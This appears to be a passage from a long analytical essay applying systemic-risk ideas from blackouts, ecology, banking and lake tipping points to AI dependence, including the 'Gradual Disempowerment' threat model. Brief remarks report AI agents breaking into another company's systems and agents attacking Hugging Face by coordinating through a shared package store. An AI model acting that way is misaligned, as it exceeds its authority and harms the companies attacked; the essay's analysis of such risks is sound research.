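Researchers also need comparable measures of size. Knight Capital lost money, the CrowdStrike update crashed computers, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. No single scale covers all three, and only counting incidents would treat them as equal. Even careful records can be wrong about the largest events. Carreras and colleagues raised the official figures for four of the largest western blackouts, partly because companies had filed their reports in a hurry.

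A small sample also makes the tail exponent α hard to estimate. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events in the tail. With 25 tail events and an estimate of 1.2, the standard error is 0.24, so the data can't show whether α is above 1, as it must be for the mean to be finite. Researchers would need about 144 tail events to put an estimate of 1.2 two standard errors above 1.

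It may be easier to measure how failures spread. Carreras and colleagues note that the branching ratio, the average number of further line failures that each failure causes, has no heavy tail, and that a year of data from a large utility is enough to estimate it. An operator of AI agents could similarly log which errors led to others and estimate the ratio long before a very large failure occurred. This would not help with a faulty update that hits every agent directly.

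### Does preventing small failures cause large ones?

People often make this argument about forests. If firefighters put out every small fire, dead wood builds up and eventually feeds a fire that they can't stop. The argument works only if small failures remove something dangerous, or if preventing them leads people to add it.

Dobson and colleagues make the second kind of argument about power grids. In their model, an upgrade can make blackouts less frequent at first but can eventually make large ones more frequent, as growing demand uses up the spare capacity. This shows the effect is possible, but it would be hard to confirm in a real grid. A western blackout of more than 10,000 megawatts happens about once every 11 years. If an upgrade doubled that rate, 22 years of data would contain about four such blackouts instead of two. But even if the rate had not changed, there would be a 14%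 chance of at least four.

The claim also isn't true of every safety measure. Carreras and colleagues note that some measures reduce both small and large blackouts. In another grid model, Heiko Hoffmann and David Payton found in 2014 that upgrading lines at random, much like preventive maintenance, made large cascades less likely. But Daniel Cajueiro and Roberto Andrade found some support for the forest argument in 2010, when deliberately setting off small and medium avalanches in sandpile models made large ones rarer.

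For AI, it matters whether a measure removes a fault or only hides it. Fixing a bug that caused wrong invoices doesn't make a larger failure more likely later. But suppose a program silently moves customers to a second model whenever the first is down. They never notice the outages, so they may dismiss the staff who could do the work by hand, and an outage of both models would then do more harm. The program could keep service running and still avoid some of this danger by telling customers how often it switches.

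### Does reliance on AI grow slowly enough?

A blackout is over within a day, while demand for electricity grows over years. This difference in timescales matters because, as *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) explains, avalanches have a typical size and no longer follow an exact power law if new stress arrives while they are under way. Adding stress this slowly, known as slow driving, may not be strictly necessary, since *Emergence and complexity in theoretical models of self-organized criticality* (2017) describes a model with fast driving that still has a power-law tail. Slow driving is also not enough on its own, as *Self-organized criticality due to a separation of energy scales* points out.

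AI outages may meet the condition, because they usually last hours, while customers come to rely on a service over months. Errors that nobody notices may not meet it. If a model gives slightly wrong medical advice for six months, its developer may replace it, and hospitals may give it more work, before the effects of the first errors are over.

A sandpile also settles into its critical state only after many avalanches, all under the same rules, whereas AI is changing quickly. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. A record of AI failures as long as the 22 years of blackout data would therefore combine very different systems.

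Looking for the feedback that returns a system to its critical state would be a better test than looking at the sizes of failures. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) argues that self-organization requires this tendency to return, which researchers can measure directly. For AI services, they could track providers' spare computing capacity and customers' ability to work without the services. The theory predicts that both shrink in quiet periods and recover after failures. If they only shrink, the system is becoming more fragile, but it isn't organizing itself around a critical point.

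## Does diversity make an AI ecosystem more stable?

In the 1950s, most ecologists thought that a variety of species kept an ecosystem stable. Robert MacArthur argued in 1955 that a food web is more stable if energy can flow up it by many routes. Charles Elton pointed out that mathematical models with one predator and one prey fluctuate a lot, which suggested that webs with more species would fluctuate less. Dougoud, Vinckenbosch and colleagues note in *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2018) that nobody had tested this inference at the time. Evelyn Hutchinson wrote that there was now a "formal proof" that more links make a community more stable, but Haldane and May say in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that he had misunderstood MacArthur.

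### May's criterion

In 1970, Gardner and Ashby simulated random systems of up to ten parts and found that they suddenly became unstable once enough of the parts were connected. Two years later, Robert May calculated this threshold for large systems.

May described an ecosystem near equilibrium with a community matrix, a table with one row and one column for each of its *S* species. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the effect of a small rise in species *j* on the growth of species *i*. The numbers on the diagonal are each species' effect on itself. May set these to −1 to make each species self-damping, meaning that on its own it would return to its old level after a disturbance. Each of the other numbers is zero unless the two species are linked, which happens with probability *C*. If they are linked, the number is drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard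 deviation of σ.

Any disturbance is a mixture of patterns that grow or shrink at different rates. These rates are the real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues, and the system returns to equilibrium only if all of them are negative. Without self-damping, the eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill a disc around zero with a radius of σ√(*SC*). Self-damping moves the disc one unit to the left, so the system is almost certainly stable if

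σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is more than 1. The square root appears because about *SC* other species affect each species, and their positive and negative effects partly cancel out.

Suppose *C* is 0.1 and σ is 0.3. With 100 species the left side is 0.95, so the web is stable. With 150 it is 1.16, so the web is unstable. More species, more links and stronger links all make a random web less stable, which is the opposite of what Elton and MacArthur expected.

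### The same links in a different arrangement

Large ecosystems do exist, so May concluded that ecologists should look for the "devious strategies" that keep them stable. One is how species are paired. Suppose two species each have self-damping of 1 and affect each other with strength *a*. If each helps the other, a rise in either raises the other, and both keep growing if *a* is more than 1. If one eats the other, more prey means more predators, which then reduce the prey, and the disturbance dies out however large *a* is.

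In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) worked out how such pairs affect large webs. The last column of the table applies their limits to the example above.

| How linked species affect each other | Limit on σ√(*SC*) | Largest stable web if *C* = 0.1 and σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gains and the other loses | 2.75 | 841 species |
| At random | 1 | 111 species |
| Both gain or both lose | 0.61 | 41 species |

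All three webs have links of the same typical strength, with as many positive effects as negative ones. Only the pairing differs.

Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, reaches a related result without random matrices and lets self-damping vary between species. If a predator gains 0.9 from its prey and the prey loses 0.7, the imbalance between them is half the difference, or 0.1. Thorne shows that, by one common measure of a disturbance's size, only such imbalances can make it grow. This pair is stable if the weaker self-damping is more than 0.1, even though both effects are much larger. In a large web, this method guarantees stability only if the imbalances of all the pairs together stay below the weakest self-damping. Thorne presents this as a new way of looking at May's result, not a refutation.

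Many ecologists also thought that weak links stabilize food webs. Weakening every link lowers σ, which makes May's criterion easier to meet. But Allesina and Tang found that, at the same σ, predator–prey webs were less stable when they had many weak links and a few strong ones. Realistic food-web structure also made them less stable. In one set of simulations, the largest web that was stable at least half the time had 745 species when predators and prey were paired at random, but only 295 in a widely used model of real food webs. With fully random links, it had 109.

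May suggested that dividing a web into blocks might make it more stable. Working from Gardner and Ashby's results, he calculated that a web of 12 species with 15% of the possible links would almost never be stable. If the species were split into three separate blocks of four, with 45% of the possible links inside each, all three blocks would be stable together 35% of the time. But *SC* is 1.8 in both cases, so May's formula for large webs predicts no difference. The blocks were stable more often because they were small, and a small web past the threshold can still be stable by chance.

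### Stable populations or a working ecosystem?

May assumed that an equilibrium exists in which every species survives. Dougoud and colleagues checked this and found that it becomes unlikely in large random webs. Let *K* stand for σ√(*SC*). With self-damping of 1 and the most favorable growth rates, the chance that all *S* species have positive populations is about

Φ(√(1 − *K*²)/*K*)<sup>*S*</sup>,

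where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below *z*. For 100 species, this is 93% if *K* is 0.3 but only 1.4% if *K* is 0.5. In the earlier example, where *K* is 0.95, it is practically zero, although the web passes May's test. Dougoud and colleagues found that very weak links can make large webs both stable and able to keep all their species.

Experiments seem to support the older view. According to *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?*, laboratory and field studies tend to find that more diverse communities are more productive and vary less. This doesn't contradict May, because a community's total output can be steady while its individual populations fluctuate. Suppose two grasses each produce 50 tons in a normal year. In a dry year one produces 30 and the other 70, and in a wet year the amounts are reversed. Each grass's output differs from normal by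 40% in those years, but the meadow always produces 100 tons. *Systemic Risk in Ecology and Engineering* reports that some ecologists think the unstable populations keep the whole steady, since species can replace one another.

The steadiness of the total is closer to what matters for systemic risk, which is about whether a system keeps doing its job. If half the customers of one AI model move to another after an outage and never come back, the market hasn't returned to its old equilibrium, but those customers still have a service.

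### Banks that diversify in the same way

In 2011, May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England applied these ideas to banks. They argued that when each bank diversifies by spreading its holdings, the banks can become less diverse as a group. Their simplest example has *N* banks and *N* unrelated kinds of asset. Each asset has a small chance ε of falling far enough in value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else.

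If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε, and all of them fail together with probability ε<sup>*N*</sup>. If every bank instead holds an equal share of every asset, the banks are identical, and they all fail together with probability

*N*<sup>*N*</sup>ε<sup>*N*</sup>/*N*!.

If five banks each have a 10% chance of failure, spreading the assets among them lowers that chance to 0.026%. But it raises the chance that all five fail together from 0.001% to 0.026%. Haldane and May thought something similar happened before the 2008 crisis, when banks came to rely on the same kinds of funding, complex loans and risk models.

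Nicholas Beale and colleagues, whose work Haldane and May drew on, described the dilemma this creates for regulators. The safest choice for each bank can be bad for the system, because the harm grows faster than the number of banks that fail. In the example, about one bank fails every two periods on average when the banks hold separate assets. Identical banks would do more harm overall only if the failure of all five were roughly 2,000 times as harmful as the failure of one. Real assets often fall together, so spreading investments across them protects a bank less, and the case for diversity is stronger than in this example.

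Firms that all combine answers from the same three AI models would be in a similar position. Each would be better protected against a mistake by one model, but when the combined answer was wrong, every firm would be relying on it.

### Is it safe to argue from ecology?

In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson argued that an analogy can help explain a system without being a safe basis for policy, just as a paper plane helps explain flight but nobody would fly in one the size of a 747. He wrote that a tiny change in the assumptions of a complex-systems model can turn a stable result into an unstable one. He also argued that traders and the links between them can change almost instantly, which standard models of food webs don't allow for. He wanted researchers to test such models rigorously against financial data before anyone based policy on them.

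The economist Thomas Lux, writing alongside Johnson in *Nature*, mostly supported Haldane and May. He didn't think banks were like predators and prey, but he thought systems with similar connections may behave similarly even if their parts have little in common. He wanted data on how derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) change the network of banks, and an explanation of how banks choose whom to deal with.

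Haldane and May had themselves called their models deliberately oversimplified. They also noted that today's ecosystems are the survivors of long evolution, while financial systems are young and governments protect some of the largest banks. According to Discover, May responded to the criticism by saying that bankers could still learn some simple lessons from nature.

Ecology gives an example of Johnson's problem. In the table above, changing only how the effects are paired moves the limit from 41 species to 841. Anyone who applied May's criterion to banks or AI without knowing which way the effects run could be wrong by a factor of 20. That is a strong objection to using his threshold for policy, but a weaker one to Haldane and May's point about identical banks, which rests on simple probability, not ecology. Some ecologists think random webs like May's are most useful as a baseline for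 comparison, according to *Fluctuation spectra of large random dynamical systems reveal hidden structure*.

### What are the species in an AI ecosystem?

To apply May's criterion to AI, researchers would have to decide what the numbers in the matrix stand for. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* explains that the "species" can be any interacting parts, such as banks. In AI, they could be models, companies or individual agents. The quantity that varies could be the number of requests waiting at a service or errors in an agent's work.

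If the variable is the number of errors at each agent, the interaction strength is how fast errors at one agent cause errors at another. Self-damping is how fast an agent's errors disappear without help from other agents, for example because its user corrects them. In a hypothetical fleet, each agent loses 20% of its errors every hour, and each error changes the number of errors at every linked agent by 0.03 an hour. If these effects were randomly positive or negative, May's criterion would allow about 44 links per agent, since 0.03 × √44 is just under 0.2.

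But an error at one agent usually causes more errors at others. If all the effects are positive, they add up instead of canceling out, and the fleet is stable only if each agent has at most 6 links. This is the same threshold as a branching ratio of 1. An error lasts five hours on average, so if each agent has 20 links, an error directly causes an average of 20 × 0.03 × 5 = 3 others.

An agent that checks other agents' work is more like a predator whose prey is errors. It finds more errors when there are more to find, which reduces their number. Allesina and Tang's result suggests that such predator-prey pairs could make a large fleet more stable. But the comparison fails if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agents it checks, because it then misses those errors.

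May's criterion counts the parts of a system but doesn't measure how different they are, so a hundred agents that run the same model count as a hundred species. Replacing them with a hundred different models helps only if it changes the links or the self-damping, for instance because one model is less likely to accept another's mistake. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* reports that complex systems are more likely to be stable if their parts respond at different speeds, which is another possible benefit of diversity. Copies of one model with the same instructions may all react at the same time.

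Stability may also depend on how the links are arranged. Rebuilding Macroeconomics describes research on trophic coherence, which is high when each species eats only species one level below its own. Food webs with high coherence are much more stable. The supply side of AI looks fairly coherent, since applications rely on models, models on cloud services and cloud services on chips. Agents that call on one another don't follow these levels, so adding them could make the network less coherent.

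### Which kinds of diversity help?

Experiments give some support to using different *models*, but only if they fail under different conditions. A second grass species protects a meadow from drought only if it tolerates drought better than the first. Likewise, a second model gives no protection against a false report that both models treat as true.

Training models on different data could make them fail under different conditions. Ecology supports this in principle, but it can't be used to determine how different the data would have to be, so buyers would still have to count how often two models are both wrong on the same input.

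Different *providers* are more like separate meadows of the same grass. A fire in one meadow leaves the others standing, but a disease can kill them all. Shared flaws are like the disease, and changing provider did little to lower the correlation between models in the trading study by Ross and colleagues. Surviving grasses can also take a season or two to spread into the gap, while a provider that takes over another's customers needs spare computing capacity the same day.

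Different *environments* separate the agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a package store they all used. Separate stores would have closed that channel, while a mixture of models with access to the same store might still have used it. Simon Levin, the ecologist at the New York conference, compared such separation to firebreaks. He also warned that an isolated part is less able to survive a shock and may be cut off from help. A hospital with its own isolated AI system would be safe from bad instructions elsewhere, but might be unable to switch to another hospital's model when its own failed.

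Diversity without separation can make an attack easier. Suppose a fleet uses ten models equally, and each independently has a 5% chance of a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The chance that at least one model has such a flaw is 40%. If the agents work separately, an attacker who exploits one flawed model gets a tenth of the fleet. If they share a workspace and trust what they find there, one compromised agent may be enough to mislead the rest, and using a single model with a 5% chance of a flaw would have been safer. Separation alone isn't enough either. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, it doesn't protect against a fault in an AI model that every part of the fleet uses.

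Researchers could test these effects much as ecologists test mixtures of species. They could give the same work to fleets with one, two or five models, in one shared workspace or in several, and then introduce outages and false information. The main measure would be the total correct work each fleet completed. If mixed fleets were steadier only in separate workspaces, operators would have reason to separate their agents before paying for more models.

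## Could dependence on AI pass a point from which return is hard?

May's criterion is a test of whether a system returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. Some systems have a second equilibrium, and a large enough disturbance can leave them there. Shallow lakes are the standard example. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes a clear state and a turbid one. In a clear lake, plants hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. In a turbid lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Waves and fish stir up the bare sediment, and the fish eat most of the tiny animals, so the algae spread.

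A clear lake can take in more nutrients for a long time with little visible change, then suddenly turn cloudy. Cutting nutrients back to their level just before the switch may not clear the water, because its plants are gone. But according to Scheffer, managers can often make the lake clear again by temporarily reducing the number of fish.

Even this example is disputed. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, studied chlorophyll-a, the pigment that indicates how much algae a lake contains. They don't think a second equilibrium helps explain its long-term patterns. If they are right, algae may follow nutrients more smoothly than Scheffer's account suggests.

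### The simplest system with two stable states

One of the simplest equations with this behavior is

d*x*/d*t* = *h* + *x* − *x*³.

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as how turbid a lake is, and *h* is the outside pressure on it, such as nutrients. The term *x* is feedback that pushes the system further from zero, and the term −*x*³ limits how far it goes.

If *h* is 0, the system can rest at −1 or 1. It can also balance at 0, but the slightest push sends it toward one of the other two states. As *h* rises, the low state and this dividing point move toward each other. They meet when *h* is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, and both disappear. The system then has to move to the high state. A tipping point is a value of the outside pressure at which the system's current state disappears.

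| *h* | State while *h* slowly rises | State while *h* slowly falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Once the system has tipped, lowering *h* from 0.4 to 0.3 hardly changes anything. The low state returns only if *h* falls below −0.385. This is the hysteresis that Simon Levin described in lakes. Between the two thresholds, the state depends on the system's history as well as on *h*.

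A sudden shock can also tip the system while *h* stays the same. At *h* = 0, the shock has to raise *x* by more than 1 to move it from the low state past the dividing point. At *h* = 0.3, an increase of 0.45 is enough. Removing fish from a turbid lake is the same kind of shock in the opposite direction.

If the feedback opposes change, so that the equation is *h* − *x* − *x*³, the system has only one state for each value of *h*. That state rises and falls with the pressure, without hysteresis.

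### Do systems give a warning before they tip?

In the first equation, a small disturbance around a stable state shrinks at a rate of 3*x*² − 1. This rate falls to zero at the tipping point, so the system recovers more slowly as it approaches that point. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Each disturbance has then barely faded when the next arrives, so the usual warning signs are larger fluctuations (rising variance) and more similar successive measurements (rising autocorrelation).

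The table shows both for small random shocks and measurements taken one unit of time apart.

| *h* | Recovery rate | Variance compared with *h* = 0 | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 2.3 times | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 10.5 times | 0.83 |

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested such signs on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Over three years, they gradually added predatory fish to change the lake's food web and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

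Outside experiments, researchers rarely have a second lake for comparison. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, point out that researchers had mostly tried the warning signs on systems they already knew were approaching a transition. Such tests provide little evidence about false alarms. Variance can also rise for other reasons, and a common statistical test for a rising trend is misleading here. Suppose an analyst has 100 daily measurements and calculates the variance over every run of 50 days. This gives 51 values, but neighboring runs share 49 of their 50 days. The test treats the values as independent, so with enough data it will find a "significant" trend whether or not the system is near a tipping point.

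Boettiger and Hastings explain that a system can tip without warning signs if a large outside shock pushes it over, random fluctuations carry it across, or the pressure on it rises too fast for a trend to show. To estimate how often an indicator fails, they fit two models to the data, one stable and one approaching a tipping point, then simulate 500 series from each and count the false and missed alarms. They find that common indicators have severe error rates even under favorable assumptions.

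For dependence on AI, an analyst could measure how long offices take to catch up after each outage. A longer recovery might be a warning sign, or might only mean that the outages had become longer. AI is also improving fast, so the pressure to rely on it may rise too quickly for these methods to work.

### How many people does it take to change a convention?

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a social threshold in 1978. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, the next once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If we replace the person who needs one other rioter with someone who needs two, only the first person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, so a survey of their average attitudes would not reveal which was close to a riot. Companies that adopt AI once enough of their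 rivals have done so could be similarly hard to predict.

In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and colleagues paid people in online groups to agree on a name for a face in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers kept using a different one. The confederates could overturn the convention when they made up about 25% of the group, but smaller minorities failed.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran similar experiments with language models. In most of them, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, and each copy chose a letter. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. With ten letters to choose from, the populations always settled on one letter,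 within 15 rounds for three of the four models.

The groups also showed biases that their members lacked at the start. When copies of Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M with no history, they picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance, yet all 40 populations settled on M.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention. The "stronger" letter is the one that populations usually chose when they started without a history.

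| Model | Population | To overturn the stronger letter | To overturn the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

These results are good evidence that groups of language models can have tipping points, but they also show that the threshold is not always 25%. Ashery and colleagues cite studies of human groups with thresholds from 0.3% to 40%. Their own numbers are rough because they ran each test ten times, or three times for Llama 3, and used only one model in each population.

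Passing such a threshold doesn't always make return hard. Llama 3.1 populations that shared the weaker letter went back to the stronger one without any committed agents. If ten agents had forced them onto the weaker letter and then left, the populations would presumably have switched back. An agent also needs no preparation to change letters once the others have changed, whereas a hospital that wants to work without AI may have to train or hire people first.

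### Lock-in and the dispute over QWERTY

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become hard to replace when it grows more useful with each new user. Suppose people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them think A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, and the other half think the opposite. Each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, so B gets no new users. If people arrive in random order, one technology, determined by chance, will eventually get this far ahead, after 441 arrivals on average.

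Escape becomes harder as A's lead grows. If A is 1,000 users ahead, B has to improve by more than 98 to attract even a newcomer who already prefers B. B might need to improve far less if everyone could agree to switch together.

Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example in 1985. He argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. He said this kept out the Dvorak layout, which was supposed to be faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. They criticized a US Navy study that supported Dvorak and pointed to a 1956 government study that found no advantage in retraining typists. If Dvorak isn't much better, people may have kept QWERTY because it was good enough.

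The same question arises when customers stay with one AI provider. A claim of harmful lock-in requires evidence both that few of them leave and that a better alternative exists, with benefits larger than the cost of moving everyone to it.

Lock-in to a provider is also different from dependence on AI. Firms that can easily replace one model with another are not closely tied to any one provider, but they may still be unable to do the work without a model.

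### The feedback behind gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover by AI. According to the paper, these systems serve people fairly well partly because they need human work and cooperation, and that need weakens as AI replaces the work.

Several kinds of feedback could then speed up the process. If firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning it, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes AI more necessary. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting rules may increase their profits. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on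 oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens.

A remedy in one area can also cause trouble in another. If governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, people may be better off, but they will depend more on the state while the state depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

Dependence on AI has a tipping point only if, over at least part of the range, each increase in reliance causes a larger one. Reinforcing feedback alone doesn't guarantee this, because if each increase causes a smaller one, the increases die out, as in a cascade with a branching ratio below 1. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong the feedback is, and they list the location of any tipping points as a question for research.

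Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose work or influence may organize against AI, and their resistance may grow as reliance does. In the equations above, strong enough resistance would reverse the sign of the feedback and leave only one state. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to displace those who resist and AI to help governments prevent unrest. Neither side measures how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička doesn't expect a smooth outcome either, and thinks society could change abruptly just because people expect very advanced AI.

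### What would have two stable values?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures would measure how much people use AI, but not whether they could stop. A firm might let AI make 90% of its decisions and still have staff who could take over tomorrow. A better measure is the share of essential work that people could do without AI with, say, a month's notice. That share could stabilize at a high level if skilled people keep training others, or at a low level if too few are left to teach.

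Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models something close to this. Let *z* be people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, from 0 to 1, and let *s* be how much they still explore problems themselves. Then

d*z*/d*t* = *ηsz*<sup>*γ*</sup>(1 − *z*) − *ρ*(1 − *s*)*z*.

The first term represents learning, at a rate set by *η*, and the second represents decay, at a rate set by *ρ*. If *γ* is greater than 1, capacity is hard to rebuild from a low level, because learning depends on mentors and existing routines.

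In Battu's numerical example, *γ* is 2 and using AI reduces exploration. Without AI, capacity settles at about 0.95. When AI use is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, capacity settles at 0.71. When AI use exceeds 0.583, the high state disappears and capacity drifts toward zero.

Passing this tipping point doesn't immediately make the loss permanent. With the same numbers, people who give up AI completely will recover as long as their capacity is still above about 0.05. If they only reduce their use to 0.5, their capacity must still be at least 0.29. Below these levels, they would need training to get back over the threshold, much as a turbid lake needs someone to remove the fish. Recovery therefore depends on how long people wait before cutting back, as well as on how much AI they use.

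The result depends on the assumption about *γ*. Battu notes that recovery is smooth if *γ* is between 0 and 1, and that the numbers in the example are only illustrative. AI that encourages people to explore more would raise capacity in this model. Researchers could check the assumption about *γ* by comparing how quickly new staff learn in departments with many skilled colleagues and in those with few.

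Park, Kim and Han (2026) estimate a threshold in *The enrichment paradox*. In their simulations, people keep over 80% of their capability while AI is less than 80% as capable as human experts, but eventually keep only 16% when AI reaches 90%. The steepest fall comes when AI is about 85% as capable as experts. By the benchmark scores in the paper, GPT-4 had already reached 86% in March 2023.

The evidence for this threshold is weak. In each of four fields, including colonoscopy, Park and colleagues chose a rate of forgetting to match a single observed decline. They acknowledge that this leaves no degrees of freedom to test the model. They also fitted the model to 20 years of mathematics scores from 15 countries, but used internet adoption in place of AI use.

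Their claim that recovery would be extremely slow is also doubtful. They put the timescale at 100/*α*, where *α* is the rate of learning. But under the same equation, people with no capability who stopped delegating altogether would regain half of full capability in about 4.6/*α*, less than a twentieth of that time.

### A threshold, slow drift or ordinary switching costs?

In *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), Manjana Milkoreit warned that researchers overuse the term "tipping point" by applying it to social changes without showing that the changes have its defining features. People could easily misapply the term to dependence on AI, which might be slow or expensive to reverse for two other reasons.

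One possibility is drift, in which staff lose a little skill each month and regain it at a similar rate once they practice again. A long period of reliance would then take a long time to undo, but recovery would remain possible.

The other is switching costs, which can produce hysteresis without any feedback between firms. Suppose doing a job by hand costs 100 a year, and changing methods in either direction adds the equivalent of 10 a year. A firm will adopt AI when its price falls below 90 and give it up only when the price rises above 110. Between those prices, the firm keeps whichever method it already uses. But it can return whenever it is willing to pay the switching cost, and its decision doesn't make return harder for anyone else. That would change if so many firms switched that schools stopped teaching the work and there was nobody left to hire who could do it.

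So far, the evidence best supports ordinary switching costs as a reason return could be hard. The Financial Stability Board found that changing cloud provider is expensive, though this is more about dependence on suppliers than on AI itself. Gradual drift into dependence is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies gave mixed evidence on whether doctors lose skills when they use AI. None of this evidence shows a threshold beyond which return becomes hard.

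A stronger test would follow hospitals that gave up an AI tool after relying on it to different degrees and that had the same budget for retraining. If the loss were only drift, all would recover, but those that had lost more skill would take longer. If there were a threshold, only hospitals above a certain level of remaining skill would recover, and the rest would stay dependent or get worse.

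## Can the financial measures of systemic risk be rebuilt for AI?

A hospital's ability to work without AI has no market price and appears in no published accounts. Banks are easier to measure, because they report their debts and investors trade their shares every day. After the 2008 crisis, economists used this data to estimate which firms would do the most damage if they failed. Some of their measures rely on share prices, and others trace losses through a network. Regulators use a scorecard.

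### Measures based on share prices

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a firm or a market exceeds only on its worst days, for example the worst 5%. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, measure how much the value at risk of the whole financial system grows when one firm gets into trouble:

ΔCoVaR = VaR(system | firm in distress) − VaR(system | firm in its median state).

The vertical bar means "given that". If the system's value at risk is 2% when a bank has an ordinary day and 3.2% when the bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 1.2 percentage points.

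Marginal expected shortfall (MES) works in the opposite direction, as *On the Past, Present, and Future of the Diebold-Yilmaz Approach to Dynamic Network Connectedness* (2022) points out. It is the average loss on a firm's shares when the whole market does very badly:

MES = E(loss on the firm's shares | extreme market fall).

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, also take the firm's debts into account. They estimate how much capital a firm would lack after the market fell by more than 10% in a month. If the firm has debts of *D* and shares worth *W*, and the shares would lose a fraction *m* of their value in such a crisis, then

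SRISK = *kD* − (1 − *k*)*W*(1 − *m*).

Here *k* is the share of its assets that a firm should fund with its own money, which Brownlees and Engle set at 8%. Suppose a bank has debts of 90 and shares worth 10, and the shares would lose 40% of their value. The shares would then be worth 6, and debts and shares together would total 96. The bank would need 8% of that, or 7.68, so its SRISK is the shortfall of 1.68. A negative result means the bank has capital to spare.

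### Did these measures identify the right firms?

SRISK had some success in predicting which firms would get into trouble. Brownlees and Engle found that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were among the top contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005, and all five later collapsed or needed official support. *Systemic risk in Danish banks* (2016) found SRISK a very good predictor of which Danish banks needed public capital in 2007–09. But by the same measure, Citigroup and AIG, which needed two of the largest American rescues, seemed to have enough capital until July 2007, when the crisis was already beginning.

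Brownlees and Engle also tested whether SRISK in March 2008 predicted how much support 95 US financial firms later received from the Federal Reserve. A model that used each firm's industry, size, volatility and recent fall in share price explained 18.2% of the variation in support. Adding SRISK improved this slightly, to 21.5%.

Adrian and Brunnermeier report that their forecast from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of ΔCoVaR during the crisis. This shows that the measure is partly predictable, but not that it identifies the firms that do the most damage.

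A more basic objection is that simpler measures do nearly as well. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, calculated all three measures for 94 US financial firms from 2000 to 2010. On 45.7% of days, no firm ranked in the top ten on all three. Between 2008 and 2010, a firm's beta, which measures how strongly its shares move with the market, explained 95% of the differences in MES between firms. Liabilities alone explained 83% of the differences in SRISK. Since beta measures systematic risk, a ranking by MES may have little to do with systemic risk.

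Brownlees and Engle compared whole rankings and found much weaker links between SRISK and simpler figures such as debt, leverage and volatility, with rank correlations that never exceeded 0.40. Both results could be right, because a few very large firms can dominate a comparison of amounts but not one of ranks. Researchers also can't check which measure was correct because, as Benoit and colleagues explain, nobody can observe how much a particular firm contributed to a crisis, even afterward.

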